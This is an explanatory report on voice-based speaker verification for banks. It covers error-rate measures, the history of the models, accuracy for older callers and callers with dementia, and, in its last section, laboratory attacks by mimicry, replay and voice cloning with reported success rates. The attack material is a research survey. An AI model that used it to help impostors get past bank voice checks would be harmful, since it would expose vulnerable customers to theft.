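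A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine calls accepted against the share of false claims accepted, at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing. It also equals the chance that a random genuine call scores higher than a random false claim. The ten genuine calls and ten false claims make 100 pairs, and the genuine call scores higher in 94 of them, so the area is 0.94. In the other six pairs, the genuine call at 0.71 scores below one false claim (0.72), the one at 0.66 scores below two, and the one at 0.58 scores below three. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports an average area of 0.933 and an average EER of 10.9% for 12 models on recordings of native English speakers.

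Neither number says where a bank should set its threshold, which depends on what each error costs. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, set out the standard rule. Engineers first calibrate the score, using labelled calls to convert it into a log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the speech would be if it came from the customer than if it came from someone else. If p is the share of callers who are genuine, the best threshold is:

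log(cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection) − log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a false acceptance does 1,000 times as much harm as a false rejection, and 999 callers in 1,000 are genuine. The harm ratio and the odds that a caller is genuine almost cancel, so the threshold is about 0, and the bank should accept a caller whenever the speech fits the customer better than it fits a stranger. If rejecting one customer does ten times as much harm as rejecting others, because she has dementia and will fail the fallback questions, the best threshold for her is lower by the natural log of 10, about 2.3. But a lower threshold would also let in more impostors, and someone who cannot check her own statements may be slow to notice a theft.

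### From Gaussian mixtures to self-supervised models

Early systems used a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves, which engineers fitted to frames of speech from many people. This universal background model described speech in general. To enrol a customer, the system shifted the curves to fit that person's recordings. On later calls, it checked whether the new speech fitted the shifted curves better than the original ones.

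These models were unwieldy because a model with 2,048 curves and 60 features per frame needs 122,880 numbers for the centres of the curves alone. *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification* (Dehak, Kenny and colleagues, 2011) described a way to compress each recording into a much shorter list, later known as an i-vector. The method treats the long list of centres for a recording as m + Tw, where m comes from the background model, T is a large matrix estimated from many recordings, and w is the i-vector, typically a few hundred numbers. But w mixes differences between speakers with differences between telephone lines and microphones, because the method doesn't use speaker labels to separate them. A second model, usually probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), had to separate them when comparing two i-vectors.

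Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-vectors*, replaced the i-vector with 512 numbers produced by a neural network trained to tell speakers apart, but kept PLDA for the comparison. The network used the mean and standard deviation pooling described above. Because it was trained with speaker labels, it gained much more than the i-vector system from noise and echo added to the training recordings. On Cantonese telephone calls, these additions reduced its EER from 8.00% to 5.86%, while a standard i-vector system improved only from 9.23% to 8.95%.

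ECAPA-TDNN changed the pooling layer to give each frame a different weight for each feature, so that one feature can depend mostly on vowels and another on consonants. The network also rescales features according to the whole recording, and feeds the output of several layers into the embedding instead of only the last. When Desplanques and colleagues removed these parts one at a time from a smaller version, removing the rescaling raised the EER most, from 1.01% to 1.27%. With the margin-based loss, cosine similarity was enough to compare embeddings, so PLDA was no longer necessary.

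TitaNet uses layers from ContextNet, a speech recognition model, and reduces computation by processing each feature separately before combining them. Its smallest version has 6.4 million parameters and an equal error rate (EER) of 1.15%, while the largest has 25.3 million parameters and an EER of 0.68%.

The newest models start with self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled audio, for example by predicting hidden stretches of it. Li and colleagues started from w2v-BERT 2.0, which was trained on 4.5 million hours of audio in 143 languages, and trained it further on speech labelled by speaker. The network has about 580 million adjustable numbers, but they removed about 80% of these with only a small loss of accuracy. Training with speaker labels still improves accuracy. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), the best method without speaker labels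 had an EER of 2.82%, compared with 1.34% for the same kind of network trained with them.

Speaker-verification systems are usually tested on VoxCeleb1, a collection of YouTube clips of 1,251 celebrities. In the table, the i-vector result comes from *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026), the x-vector result comes from Koluguri and colleagues, and each of the other results comes from the paper that introduced the system.

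| System | Year introduced | Main change | EER on VoxCeleb1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector with PLDA | 2011 | A short list replaces a full mixture model | 8.8% |
| x-vector with PLDA | 2018 | A network learns to tell speakers apart | 2.97% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 2020 | Better weighting of frames and features | 0.87% |
| TitaNet, largest version | 2021 | Cheaper layers and more varied training speech | 0.68% |
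| w2v-BERT 2.0 system | 2025 | Self-supervised training on unlabelled audio first | 0.12% |

Training sets also grew over this period, so better design explains only part of the improvement.

### Accuracy over a telephone line

An EER of 0.12% would mean about 120 false rejections per 100,000 genuine calls, but a bank should not expect a rate that low. Celebrity interviews from YouTube have a wider range of frequencies than a telephone call, and the clips usually run for several seconds. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, reached 0.35% on four-second VoxCeleb1 clips. When they damaged the clips in 26 ways, including telephone compression, the rate was 1.99%. It had been 7.21% before they retrained the model on more varied speech. They warn that an EER below 1% on VoxCeleb1 does not prove that a model will work well in real conditions.

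Telephone speech is harder for these systems than the celebrity clips in VoxCeleb1. Barahona and colleagues entered NIST's 2024 speaker recognition evaluation, which mixed telephone and video speech in Tunisian Arabic, North African French and accented English. Their individual models had EERs between about 6.5% and 14.4%. A model from the ReDimNet family, which does very well on VoxCeleb1, had an EER of 14.3%, while an older type of network trained on the same data had 10.2%. VoxCeleb1 rankings are therefore a poor guide to which system a bank should buy.

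Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond EER*, tested four systems at NIST on interviews with the same 76 speakers, sampled at 16,000 and 8,000 times a second. Going from the higher rate to the lower raised TitaNet's EER from 4.75% to 29.70%, and ECAPA-TDNN's from 4.81% to 22.14%. The other two systems, trained largely on telephone speech, had EERs of only 7.55% and 6.06% at the lower rate. A model built for the higher rate uses frequencies above 4,000 hertz, which the lower rate can't capture, so roughly a quarter of TitaNet's 80 frequency bands would be nearly empty. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because TitaNet had EERs of 3.82% and 6.49% on two other sets of recordings at the lower rate. A bank would therefore have to test a system on its own calls to find out how well it works.

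Compressing speech for transmission seems to matter less, at least at ordinary quality. In *InterBias-SV*, average EERs with four common codecs (compression methods) ranged from 10.5% to 11.5%, compared with 10.9% for clean recordings. Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025) found in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* that accuracy falls steadily as codecs use less data, so a very poor connection could still reduce accuracy.

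Language and recording conditions also change the results. According to *NIST SRE 2016 Xvector Recipe* (2017), one x-vector system had an EER of 4.89% on Cantonese and 12.29% on Tagalog. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) reports an EER of 14.54% for a standard model on the Chinese collection CN-Celeb. Li and colleagues reached 4.67% on the same collection after training on Chinese speakers. These differences are a good reason to be cautious about how well such systems work for customers whose speech is rare in the training data because of their language, age or illness.

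### A fixed phrase or ordinary talk

A text-dependent system compares the same words each time. If the enrolment recording and the new call both contain "password", a difference between them is more likely to come from the speaker. A text-independent system may have to compare "password" with "pension", so it needs more speech to average out the differences between words.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, measured how error rates rise as speech gets shorter. On full VoxCeleb1 clips, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 0.98%. This rose to 2.88% with two seconds of speech, 7.41% with one second and 18.61% with half a second. Their own model, designed for short speech, had lower rates of 1.73%, 3.84% and 9.12% at the same three lengths. A caller who answers only "yes" and "no" therefore gives a text-independent system very little speech to analyse, even if the call lasts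 several minutes.

Ehghaghi and colleagues say that text-independent models trained on enough audio are about as accurate as text-dependent ones. That may be true for long recordings like theirs, which contained 37 seconds of speech on average, but many people would take a while to say that much to a bank.

The methods also differ in what they require of the customer. A fixed phrase requires no reading, and it requires little memory if the system plays it first. Otherwise the customer has to remember the phrase, so it works partly as a password.

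Some text-dependent systems ask for a new phrase or string of digits on each call, which makes an old recording less useful to an attacker. These changing prompts are probably the worst option for a dyslexic customer, who may have trouble reading a string of digits or following it by ear. They could be just as bad for a customer with dementia, who may forget the end of the string before saying the beginning.

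A text-independent system can verify a speaker from ordinary conversation, which demands the least memory and reading, so it should work well for many people with dyslexia. It is less certain to work well for someone with dementia who says little, or whose spouse keeps joining in, since the second voice would be mixed into the embedding.

### Why a cloned voice can pass

Nothing in the process described so far checks what produced the sound. The training labels are speakers' identities, and the loss depends only on how close a recording lies to the right speaker and how far it lies from the others. Kurnaz and colleagues point out that in speaker verification the label "same speaker" applies whether the speech comes from a human or a spoofing system. A replayed recording of the customer contains the customer's voice, so an accurate model should give it a high score. A cloned voice with the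 same characteristics should also score highly.

Training may remove clues that would help detect a replayed recording. A recording played through a loudspeaker often has extra echo, noise or distortion. Engineers add similar damage to the training recordings to make the network insensitive to it, because a genuine customer may be calling from an echoing hallway on a cheap phone.

Seo and colleagues tested software that disguises speakers by giving each one an invented voice. With one of the programs, SHADOW, verification systems matched recordings of the same invented voice with an average EER of 5.45%. For real speech, the rate was below 7% in most conditions. The systems therefore recognised invented voices about as reliably as real ones. These voices were not copies of anyone, however, and cloning is harder because the clone must be close to a particular customer's voiceprint.

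Raising the threshold is a poor defence against a clone that is close enough to the customer's voice to be accepted. If a clone scored 0.84 against the customers in the table of invented scores, a threshold of 0.84 would keep it out but would also reject seven of the ten genuine calls. To stop such a clone without rejecting most genuine calls, the bank needs a different kind of check, such as a spoofing detector that looks for traces of playback or synthesis.

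## Speaker-verification tests on people with dementia and on older speakers

Two companies that analyse speech in drug trials have tested speaker verification on people with Alzheimer's disease. People sometimes join a trial twice, or join several at once for the money, which spoils the results, and the companies wanted to see whether a voice check could catch them. The technical task is much the same as verifying a bank customer by voice.

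### Winterlight Labs' test on 659 trial participants

The larger test, by Ehghaghi and colleagues at Winterlight Labs in Toronto, used 7,084 recordings of 659 English speakers aged 55 to 80 with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Every 12 weeks for 48 weeks, the participants described a picture and listed words starting with a particular letter and members of a category such as animals. The researchers compared the recordings in pairs using TitaNet, without retraining it, and found an EER of 3.1%.

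That is more than four times TitaNet's error rate on celebrity clips, but low for a model that nobody had adapted to these speakers. A bank would probably get a higher error rate. The researchers do not mention using a telephone line, which raised TitaNet's errors sharply in one of NIST's tests. They also counted every pair of recordings by the same participant as a genuine comparison, including pairs from a single visit, while a bank usually compares a call with a voiceprint made on an earlier day. *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2023) reports a test on American celebrities in which the EER for men was 1.25% when some genuine pairs came from the same session, and 1.60% when none did.

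Ehghaghi and colleagues then split the recordings into groups. Trained transcribers had rated each one for background noise, clarity, accent and interruptions by clinicians.

| Groups compared | Speakers in each group | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Women; men | 170; 170 | 5.13%; 4.98% |
| Aged up to 70; over 70 | 197; 195 | 3.62%; 4.20% |
| No background noise; some | 125; 125 | 2.90%; 3.54% |
| Clear speech; less clear | 112; 112 | 2.85%; 3.41% |
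| No interruptions; some | 103; 103 | 2.90%; 3.38% |
| Native accent; non-native | 188; 188 | 2.97%; 2.01% |

Noise, unclear speech and age over 70 each added a little over half a percentage point. The paper gives no margins of error for these small differences. The participants whom clinicians interrupted also had lower cognitive scores, averaging 14.8 out of 30 compared with 17.7, so their illness may explain part of the difference attributed to interruptions in the table.

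Error rates for men alone and for women alone were both much higher than for the full set, because the impostors were then always the same sex as the speaker. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, men's and women's voices formed two separate clusters, so the model should rarely mistake a man for a woman. About 43% of the participants were men, so about 49% of random pairs would consist of a man and a woman. If the model makes almost no mistakes on those pairs, its false acceptances must come from the other 51%, where the rate would be about 6% instead of 3.1%. Raising the threshold a little would balance false acceptances and false rejections again at around 5%, roughly what the researchers found. A thief relying on their own voice would presumably choose a victim of the same sex, so the 5% figure is more useful to a bank than the 3.1%.

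### Severity of the disease

The researchers measured severity with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, attention, language and orientation. They classed scores of 21 to 26 as mild disease, 15 to 20 as moderate and below 15 as severe, and treated anyone scoring above 26 as a healthy control. Greater severity raised the EER by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The pattern held at the groups' original sizes and when the researchers cut each group to 25 speakers to match the healthy group.

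The people in the healthy group may also have had Alzheimer's disease. The paper describes the recordings as from patients with a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and a follow-up by the same company, *Zero-Shot Multi-Lingual Speaker Verification in Clinical Trials* (Akram, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2024), reports that all participants had a confirmed diagnosis. The 25 "controls" were therefore probably patients who did well on the test at one or more visits. If so, the study compares patients with more and less severe disease, and cannot show how much worse the system works for people with dementia than for people without it.

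Twenty-five speakers is also too few to give a stable error rate. Akram and colleagues ran the same model on 29 English speakers from the same trial and got an EER of 5.30% instead of 3.10%. The choice of speakers therefore affected the EER at least as much as severity did. The larger groups, with 244 mild, 436 moderate and 218 severe cases, are better evidence that errors rise with severity.

The extra errors might not lock patients out. Recordings of different patients were more alike in the moderate and severe groups than in the milder groups. This makes false acceptances more likely when the impostor is another patient with similar symptoms, but most people who try to rob a customer with dementia do not have dementia. A higher EER could also mean that each patient's own recordings resemble one another less, which would lead a bank's system to falsely reject patients more often. The EER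 combines false acceptances and false rejections, and the paper does not report them separately at a fixed threshold.

### The amount of speech, and other languages

These recordings averaged 37 seconds of speech, far longer than a bank's passphrase. Akram and colleagues broke down the English results by task. Picture descriptions averaged 59 seconds of speech and had an EER of 2.11%. The EER was 3.99% for listing members of a category, which averaged 21 seconds, and 4.45% for listing words by their first letter, which averaged 19 seconds. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, since someone searching for words beginning with F speaks in isolated bursts. But both explanations suggest that verification would be less accurate for a customer with dementia who answers a bank's questions with a word or two.

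The same researchers tested patients who spoke other languages. TitaNet's EER was 0.50% for 29 German speakers, 0.57% for 69 Danish speakers and 0.67% for 43 Spanish speakers, but 9.42% for 30 Arabic speakers. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of language because the groups differed in other ways. The European patients had mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, did only the picture task, and spoke for 74 to 110 seconds on average, while the Arabic speakers had schizophrenia and spoke for 22 seconds. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that there was no unimpaired group in any language.

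### Novoic's test, with a one-year follow-up

The second company is Novoic, in London. In *Speaker Verification For Remote Self-Assessments in Clinical Trials*, Meepegama, Skirrow and colleagues (2023) tested 197 adults, 104 with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease and 93 with no impairment. The participants retold a story they had just heard and listed members of a category. Some repeated a task at home on their own devices within the following week, and 102 came back a year later. According to the poster by Meepegama and colleagues, the supervised recordings came from Zoom calls or a dictaphone. The model compared 192-number embeddings, as TitaNet does.

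The company reported its results as areas under the ROC curve, where 1 would be perfect.

| Recordings compared | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Two similar stories, first session | 0.997 |
| Story and word list, first session | 0.992 |
| Same story, supervised and at home | 0.999 |
| Supervised story and word list at home | 0.998 |
| Same story, one year apart | 0.973 |
| Similar stories, one year apart | 0.996 |

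The lowest figure, 0.973, is unexpected because it comes from people retelling the same story, which should have been the easier of the two comparisons after a year. A few bad recordings could explain it. Each of the 102 genuine pairs contributes about 0.01 to the area under the curve, so three people whose two recordings hardly matched would be enough to lower it that far. It is unclear from the abstract whether this happened, or whether those people had dementia.

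More seriously, Novoic pooled people with and without impairment. The 93 unimpaired people could have raised the average and hidden worse results for the others. Only 40% of participants with impairment returned after one year, compared with 65% of those without. People whose condition had worsened were probably less likely to return, yet their voices matter most here. One year is also short for a disease that progresses over many years.

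Converting areas to error rates allows a rough comparison of the two studies. If genuine and false scores follow bell curves of the same width, an area of 0.992 corresponds to an EER of about 4.4%, and 0.999 to about 1.4%. Winterlight's 3.1% lies between them. Both studies therefore indicate that a modern system can usually recognise people with mild disease from about half a minute of speech, at least over several months. Only Winterlight tested the effect of severity, so the studies cannot be compared on it.

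When Novoic tested men and women separately, the areas under the ROC curve were all at least 0.950. By the same conversion, the lowest could mean an EER as high as 12%, so testing each sex separately may have reduced accuracy here too.

Both companies had an interest in the results. Winterlight employed all four researchers on its first paper. Novoic sponsored the trials that supplied its recordings, employed four of its paper's five authors, and had given shares or share options to all five. These ties don't justify dismissing the findings, and Winterlight published several unflattering ones. But no independent group appears to have repeated either test, and Winterlight's recordings are proprietary.

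### One threshold for every customer

Ehghaghi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, where its false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were equal, but a bank normally sets one threshold for everybody. *InterBias-SV* makes the general point that comparing two groups' equal error rates (EERs) does not measure their risk at a shared threshold. It recommends reporting both kinds of error for each group at a threshold chosen in advance on other data.

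An invented example shows how much this can matter. Each cell gives the errors in 100 genuine calls and 100 impostor calls.

| Threshold | Customers without dementia | Customers with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 1 rejected, 15 impostors accepted | 5 rejected, 5 impostors accepted |
| 0.70 | 4 rejected, 4 impostors accepted | 17 rejected, 1 impostor accepted |

The EERs are close, at 4% and 5%, but they occur at different thresholds because customers with dementia in this example tend to get lower scores. If the bank uses a threshold of 0.70 for everybody, it wrongly rejects 17% of genuine calls from customers with dementia and 4% of those from other customers. It might never notice, because if one caller in 50 has dementia, the overall rejection rate is only 4.3%.

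The real gap could be much smaller. Winterlight's tuned thresholds for the groups in its table were all between 0.73 and 0.75, so those groups' scores had not shifted far from one another. The paper gives no thresholds for the severity groups, where a shift would be most worrying. Akram and colleagues needed different thresholds for different languages and suggest that a system might have to set one for each language.

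Error rates in speaker recognition often differ between groups of people. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, describe a 2013 competition in which all 12 systems performed worse for women than for men, with error rates about 49% higher on average. They also note that older people in Mexico can use speaker recognition by telephone to prove they are alive and receive their pensions. A wrongful rejection there could keep someone from receiving their pension.

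A bank that lowered the threshold only for customers with dementia would have to know their diagnoses and accept the extra risk of theft.

### Voices that change after enrolment

Ageing also changes the voice, and the evidence on it covers longer periods than the evidence on dementia. Singh and colleagues tested ECAPA-TDNN on recordings of American celebrities made up to ten years apart. The EER rose from 1.60% to 3.49% for men and from 1.59% to 3.89% for women. Genuine speakers' scores fell over time, while impostors' scores hardly changed. At a fixed threshold, ageing will therefore mostly cause false rejections.

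Singh and colleagues tested much longer gaps using Finnish interviews. Men's EER was 5% with no gap between recordings, 19% after 20 years and 52% after 40, which is no better than guessing. But only 13 people had recordings 40 years apart, and the equipment and surroundings had probably changed as well.

It is less certain how soon ageing starts to affect speaker verification. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 adults that found no significant effect within five years. But Kelly and Hansen (2015), in *Evaluation and calibration of short-term aging effects in speaker verification*, found that men's EER rose from 2.4% to 4.4% as the gap between recordings grew from several months to three years. They used recordings made regularly under consistent conditions, which would make a small change in the voice easier to detect.

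Better models make fewer errors, although they may not stop accuracy from declining as speakers age. *Automatic Recognition of Ageing Speakers* (Kelly, 2014) found that an i-vector system made fewer errors than a Gaussian mixture system but got worse at the same rate. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) had a more encouraging result with neural networks, using weekly online videos of 293 people collected over periods of up to 17 years. Over ten years, the EER on English speakers rose from 2.89% to 3.87% for the model that did best on its general test, and from 6.43% to 8.36% for an older, weaker model.

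Studies disagree on whether voices change faster in old age. The study of 13 adults found that scores fell faster after 60. Ai and colleagues found the opposite. Over ten years, the EER rose by 0.30 points for people over 60, compared with 1.67 points for people in their forties. But they had just ten speakers over 60, and estimated ages with software. People in their sixties who post videos every week for years are also likely to be in good health, so these speakers are a poor guide to customers with dementia.

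Winterlight's participants were all 80 or younger. For *SeniorTalk*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 202 Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85 chatting in pairs, mostly for about 35 minutes. Even after they adapted three models to older speakers, the EERs ranged from 10% to 19%. Age may not be the main cause of these error rates. The study had no younger group for comparison, and in Ai and colleagues' data, the ECAPA-TDNN model had an EER of 11% on Mandarin speakers who were not selected for being old.

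Illness can change a voice much faster than ageing does. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, recorded six Dutch patients before and after major surgery for mouth cancer. The EER was 1.00% using only recordings from before surgery. It rose to 6.35% when they included recordings from the following month, and was 3.50% when they instead included recordings from about six months after surgery. The EER barely changed for six other patients, who had early-stage tumours. The groups are tiny, but comparing each patient's recordings before and after surgery avoids the usual doubt about whether two groups differ in other ways.

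A system can still verify a speaker with an unusual voice if the voice was already unusual at enrolment. In *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2022) studied more than 3,800 speakers, many with speech disorders. The EER was 2.91% for people with dysarthria (unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles), 2.40% for people with dysphonia (a disorder of the voice itself) and 3.12% for healthy adults. Whether a speech recogniser could make out the words had almost no bearing on whether the system could verify the speaker.

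Those results may overstate how well the model works, because the researchers trained it on the same kinds of speech. The healthy adults were also much younger, averaging 24 compared with about 60 for the patients, and the people with dysphonia used a different microphone. There was no dementia group. Still, the contrast with the surgery patients makes sense, because a distinctive voice can be easy to recognise as long as it stays the same. Someone who enrols after a diagnosis may therefore be recognised more reliably, for a while, than someone who enrolled ten years earlier and whose voice has changed since.

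A caller's emotional state can also affect verification. In *InterBias-SV*, the average EER on acted speech was 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, and 25.6% when the speaker enrolled in a neutral voice and was tested in a fearful one. The size of the effect is doubtful, because the average includes five models not trained to recognise speakers, and the paper warns that the processing of the recordings could not be fully verified. The effect could still matter for a customer with dementia, who may well be frightened when ringing about money that seems to have disappeared.

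### Recording the voice again

The obvious remedy for a changing voice is to enrol the speaker again. *Speaker verification in score-ageing-quality classification space* (2013) followed 18 people over 30 to 60 years and found that a threshold set from scores at enrolment worked poorly in the long run. Ai and colleagues say that voice systems need frequent updates.

It would be better for the bank to ask a customer with dementia for new recordings while the system still recognises them, because once the voice check fails they will be back to security questions. For example, if a customer's scores slip from 0.85 to 0.76 over two years and the threshold is 0.70, the bank could ask during a call in which they have just passed the check, perhaps with a carer present to help.

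A system could also update the voiceprint automatically. If each accepted call made up 10% of the updated voiceprint, the original recording would make up only about 35% after ten calls. The customer would not have to do anything, but this method works badly for someone who rarely calls, and it stops working once the system starts to reject them. An impostor who got through once would also shift the voiceprint towards the false voice, making the next attempt easier. A bank could reduce this risk by updating only after calls in which the customer had also passed another check.

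Kelly and Hansen improved accuracy without new recordings by adjusting the score for the time since enrolment. The 2013 study combined the time elapsed with measures of recording quality and reduced errors by 45%. Such corrections rely on people ageing at roughly similar rates. Dementia progresses at very different speeds from person to person, so the time since enrolment would be a weaker guide to how much a patient's voice has changed.

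Nobody yet knows how often a person with dementia should enrol again. The two company studies lasted about a year and did not report how individual patients' scores changed.

### When the voice menu fails first

Many callers have to get past an automated menu that relies on speech recognition before any identity check. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa over Zoom. Thirty had no impairment, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers transcribed the commands with two fairly small versions of the speech recognition model Whisper.

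The software mistranscribed about 32% of words for people with dementia, compared with 12% for people with no impairment and 14% for those with mild impairment. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and their voices wavered more in loudness. Quiet, wavering speech was harder for the software to transcribe. The larger version of the model narrowed the gap, so a better system might narrow it further.

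The true gap is probably wider, because these figures leave out the people who struggled most. The researchers excluded four people with severe impairment, one of whom had completed only two of the 30 commands. They also excluded two people with dementia who had trouble saying the wake word "Alexa", so few of their commands registered. Everyone also read from a script, whereas a bank's phone menu may ask callers to explain in their own words why they are calling.

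Very old age may cause similar trouble. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of older Mandarin speakers, speech recognition error rates were fairly steady from age 70 to 85 and markedly higher above that age.

A caller with dementia could have a recognisable voice but never reach the voice check because the automated menu misinterpreted the request or interrupted during a pause. Passing the call to staff after one failed attempt would avoid much of this. A passive system could then verify the caller while they explained the problem.

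### Prompted phrases, digit strings and dyslexia

None of these studies includes results for people with dyslexia. Dyslexia is not a voice disorder, so judging from what the task requires, the most likely source of difficulty is a prompt that changes on each call.

With a string of digits, the system may check the words as well as the voice. A caller with a 97% chance of getting each digit right and in the right place would have a 78% chance of getting all eight right (0.97⁸), and so would fail more than a fifth of attempts even if the voice matched every time. At 99% per digit, the chance of getting all eight right would be 92%. Long numbers seem to be awkward for people without dyslexia as well. Cohn and colleagues dropped the one command that contained a full telephone number because there were many errors in every group.

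Hesitation might also affect the voice score. Someone who enrols by chatting to staff and later reads digits haltingly from a screen gives the system two quite different kinds of speech to compare. Whether this lowers the score enough to matter is an open question, but a fairly inexpensive study could answer it. Researchers could ask people with and without dyslexia to hold a short conversation, repeat a fixed phrase, repeat digits after hearing them, and read digits aloud, then score the voice and the words separately. If only the word scores differed, the bank could fix the problem by changing the prompt.

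## Laboratory attacks with recorded and synthetic voices

Researchers have attacked speaker verification with human mimicry, replayed recordings, text-to-speech and voice conversion. Mimicry has had little success, but replay and voice cloning often work, and cloning now requires only a few seconds of the victim's speech.

### Human mimics

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2013 experiment in which professional impersonators attacked Gaussian mixture and i-vector systems. Their attempts raised the false-acceptance rate from 9.03% to 11.61%, or about 26 extra acceptances per 1,000 attempts.

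Amateurs did worse. In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019), Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues recruited six untrained Finnish speakers and used one verification system to search 7,365 celebrities for people who sounded like them. The volunteers listened to recordings of these celebrities, practised, and tried their impressions on a different system, which used x-vectors. Their scores generally did not improve. They changed how fast they spoke but barely altered their pitch or the resonances of their vocal tract, which are harder to control. A preliminary paper on the same project, *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* (Kinnunen, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2018), reports that nobody fooled the x-vector system.

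Natural resemblance seems to matter more than deliberate imitation. The two systems largely agreed on which celebrities sounded most like each volunteer, so a voice that one system rates as close to a customer's will probably be rated as close by another. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) also cites earlier studies suggesting that an impersonator has a better chance against a known target with a similar voice. A close relative is an obvious concern for a bank, because they may sound like the customer and also know the account details. These experiments did not test relatives, and six volunteers are too few to rule out an unusually gifted mimic.

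### Replayed recordings

Attacks using recordings of the customer have produced widely varying results, although a recording ought to fool the system more often than any mimic. *A Study on Replay Attack and Anti-Spoofing for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2017) describes an early experiment in which the EER rose from 1% to almost 70% when the researchers replaced live impostors with recordings of the genuine speakers. An EER above 50% means that the recordings tended to score higher than the genuine speakers' live speech.

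A later test on smartphones was less alarming. In *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021), an x-vector system accepted 25.93% of replayed recordings at a setting where it wrongly rejected 6.4% of genuine attempts. A face recognition system accepted 96.87% of the same replays. The rate for voices may be lower more because of the loudspeaker than because of the verification system, since distortion in playback lowers the match score.

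Replay needs no special software, but the attacker can use only what the customer has already said. People in the room when the customer rings the bank are best placed to record a fixed passphrase. For a customer with dementia, they may include paid carers and relatives who help with the call.

### How software copies a voice

Cloning software has to separate what somebody says from the qualities that make the voice theirs. In one common design for text-to-speech, a neural network condenses a recording of the victim into a list of numbers much like a voiceprint. Other networks combine this list with typed words to produce a pattern of sound, then convert the pattern into audio. Some newer models treat the recording as the start of a longer one and predict how it would continue with different words, so they can also copy the speaker's emotion and the background noise. Voice conversion keeps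 the words of the attacker's speech but replaces the attacker's vocal qualities with the victim's.

With the first of these designs, the cloning software and a bank's verification system may describe a voice in nearly the same way, so that speech made to fit one description also fits the other. Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, suspect that this happened in one of their tests, where an open-source verification system accepted every clone of the speakers in one collection. Its designers had trained it with the same loss function as the network that described voices for the cloning software.

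The amount of speech needed to fake a voice has fallen because engineers no longer train the software from scratch on each voice. Partway through this change, in August 2018, John Seymour and Azeem Aqil of the software company Salesforce demonstrated an attack at the DEF CON hacking conference. According to Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own*, faking a particular voice had once taken hundreds of hours of that person's speech, but they needed only a few hours because they started with a model that had already learned from other people. They also gave a commercial cloning service about 30 phrases in Seymour's voice, and the result fooled a trial version of Microsoft's voice login. The test involved one cooperative speaker and one unfinished product, so it showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

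Voice-cloning models trained on thousands of people have already learned most of the ways in which voices differ, so they need only a short sample to imitate a new one. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that current systems need three to ten seconds of speech, and uses a model trained on 581,000 hours of speech in more than 600 languages. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available models and found that clones became much more like the speaker as the sample grew to about 8 to 12 seconds, but improved little after that. A voicemail greeting can be that long, so even people who say little can have their voices cloned.

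A clone made from so little speech captures only part of the voice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Models for Enhancing Short-Utterance Speaker Verification*, added cloned speech to genuine recordings and cut a verification system's EER by 10% to 16%, so the clones must have carried information about the speaker. But longer cloned speech helped less than longer real speech.

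### Better verification against better fakes

Some newer systems resist an attack that defeated older ones. In 2015, researchers attacked the best verification systems of the time with voice conversion, using a few minutes of each victim's speech. Kamel and colleagues put the success rate at 80% to 90%, and Wenger and colleagues at above 98%. When Wenger and colleagues repeated the attack, it still got past the old systems more than 90% of the time, but Microsoft's Azure service accepted only 2% to 11% of the fake speech and a newer open-source system accepted none.

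*To what extent can ASV systems naturally defend against spoofing attacks?* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same trend in a larger test of eight verification systems, from a Gaussian mixture model to a self-supervised one, against 29 kinds of synthetic speech from the public ASVspoof collections. None of the systems had been trained to detect spoofing. The researchers compared genuine speech with false speech in the same person's voice, rather than customers with strangers. The average EER fell from 36.71% for the oldest system to 11.16% for the newest. A network that is better at telling people apart also detects more of the differences between a poor clone and its victim's voice.

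This improvement has not kept up with the attacks. The newest system's EER against ordinary strangers was 0.60%, so fake speech in the user's voice was still far more likely to fool it than a stranger speaking normally. Newer synthesis methods also fooled the systems more often than older ones, and the newest tested dated from 2019. Text-to-speech was a greater threat than voice conversion, perhaps because converted speech keeps traces of the attacker's voice.

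### Recent attacks on working products

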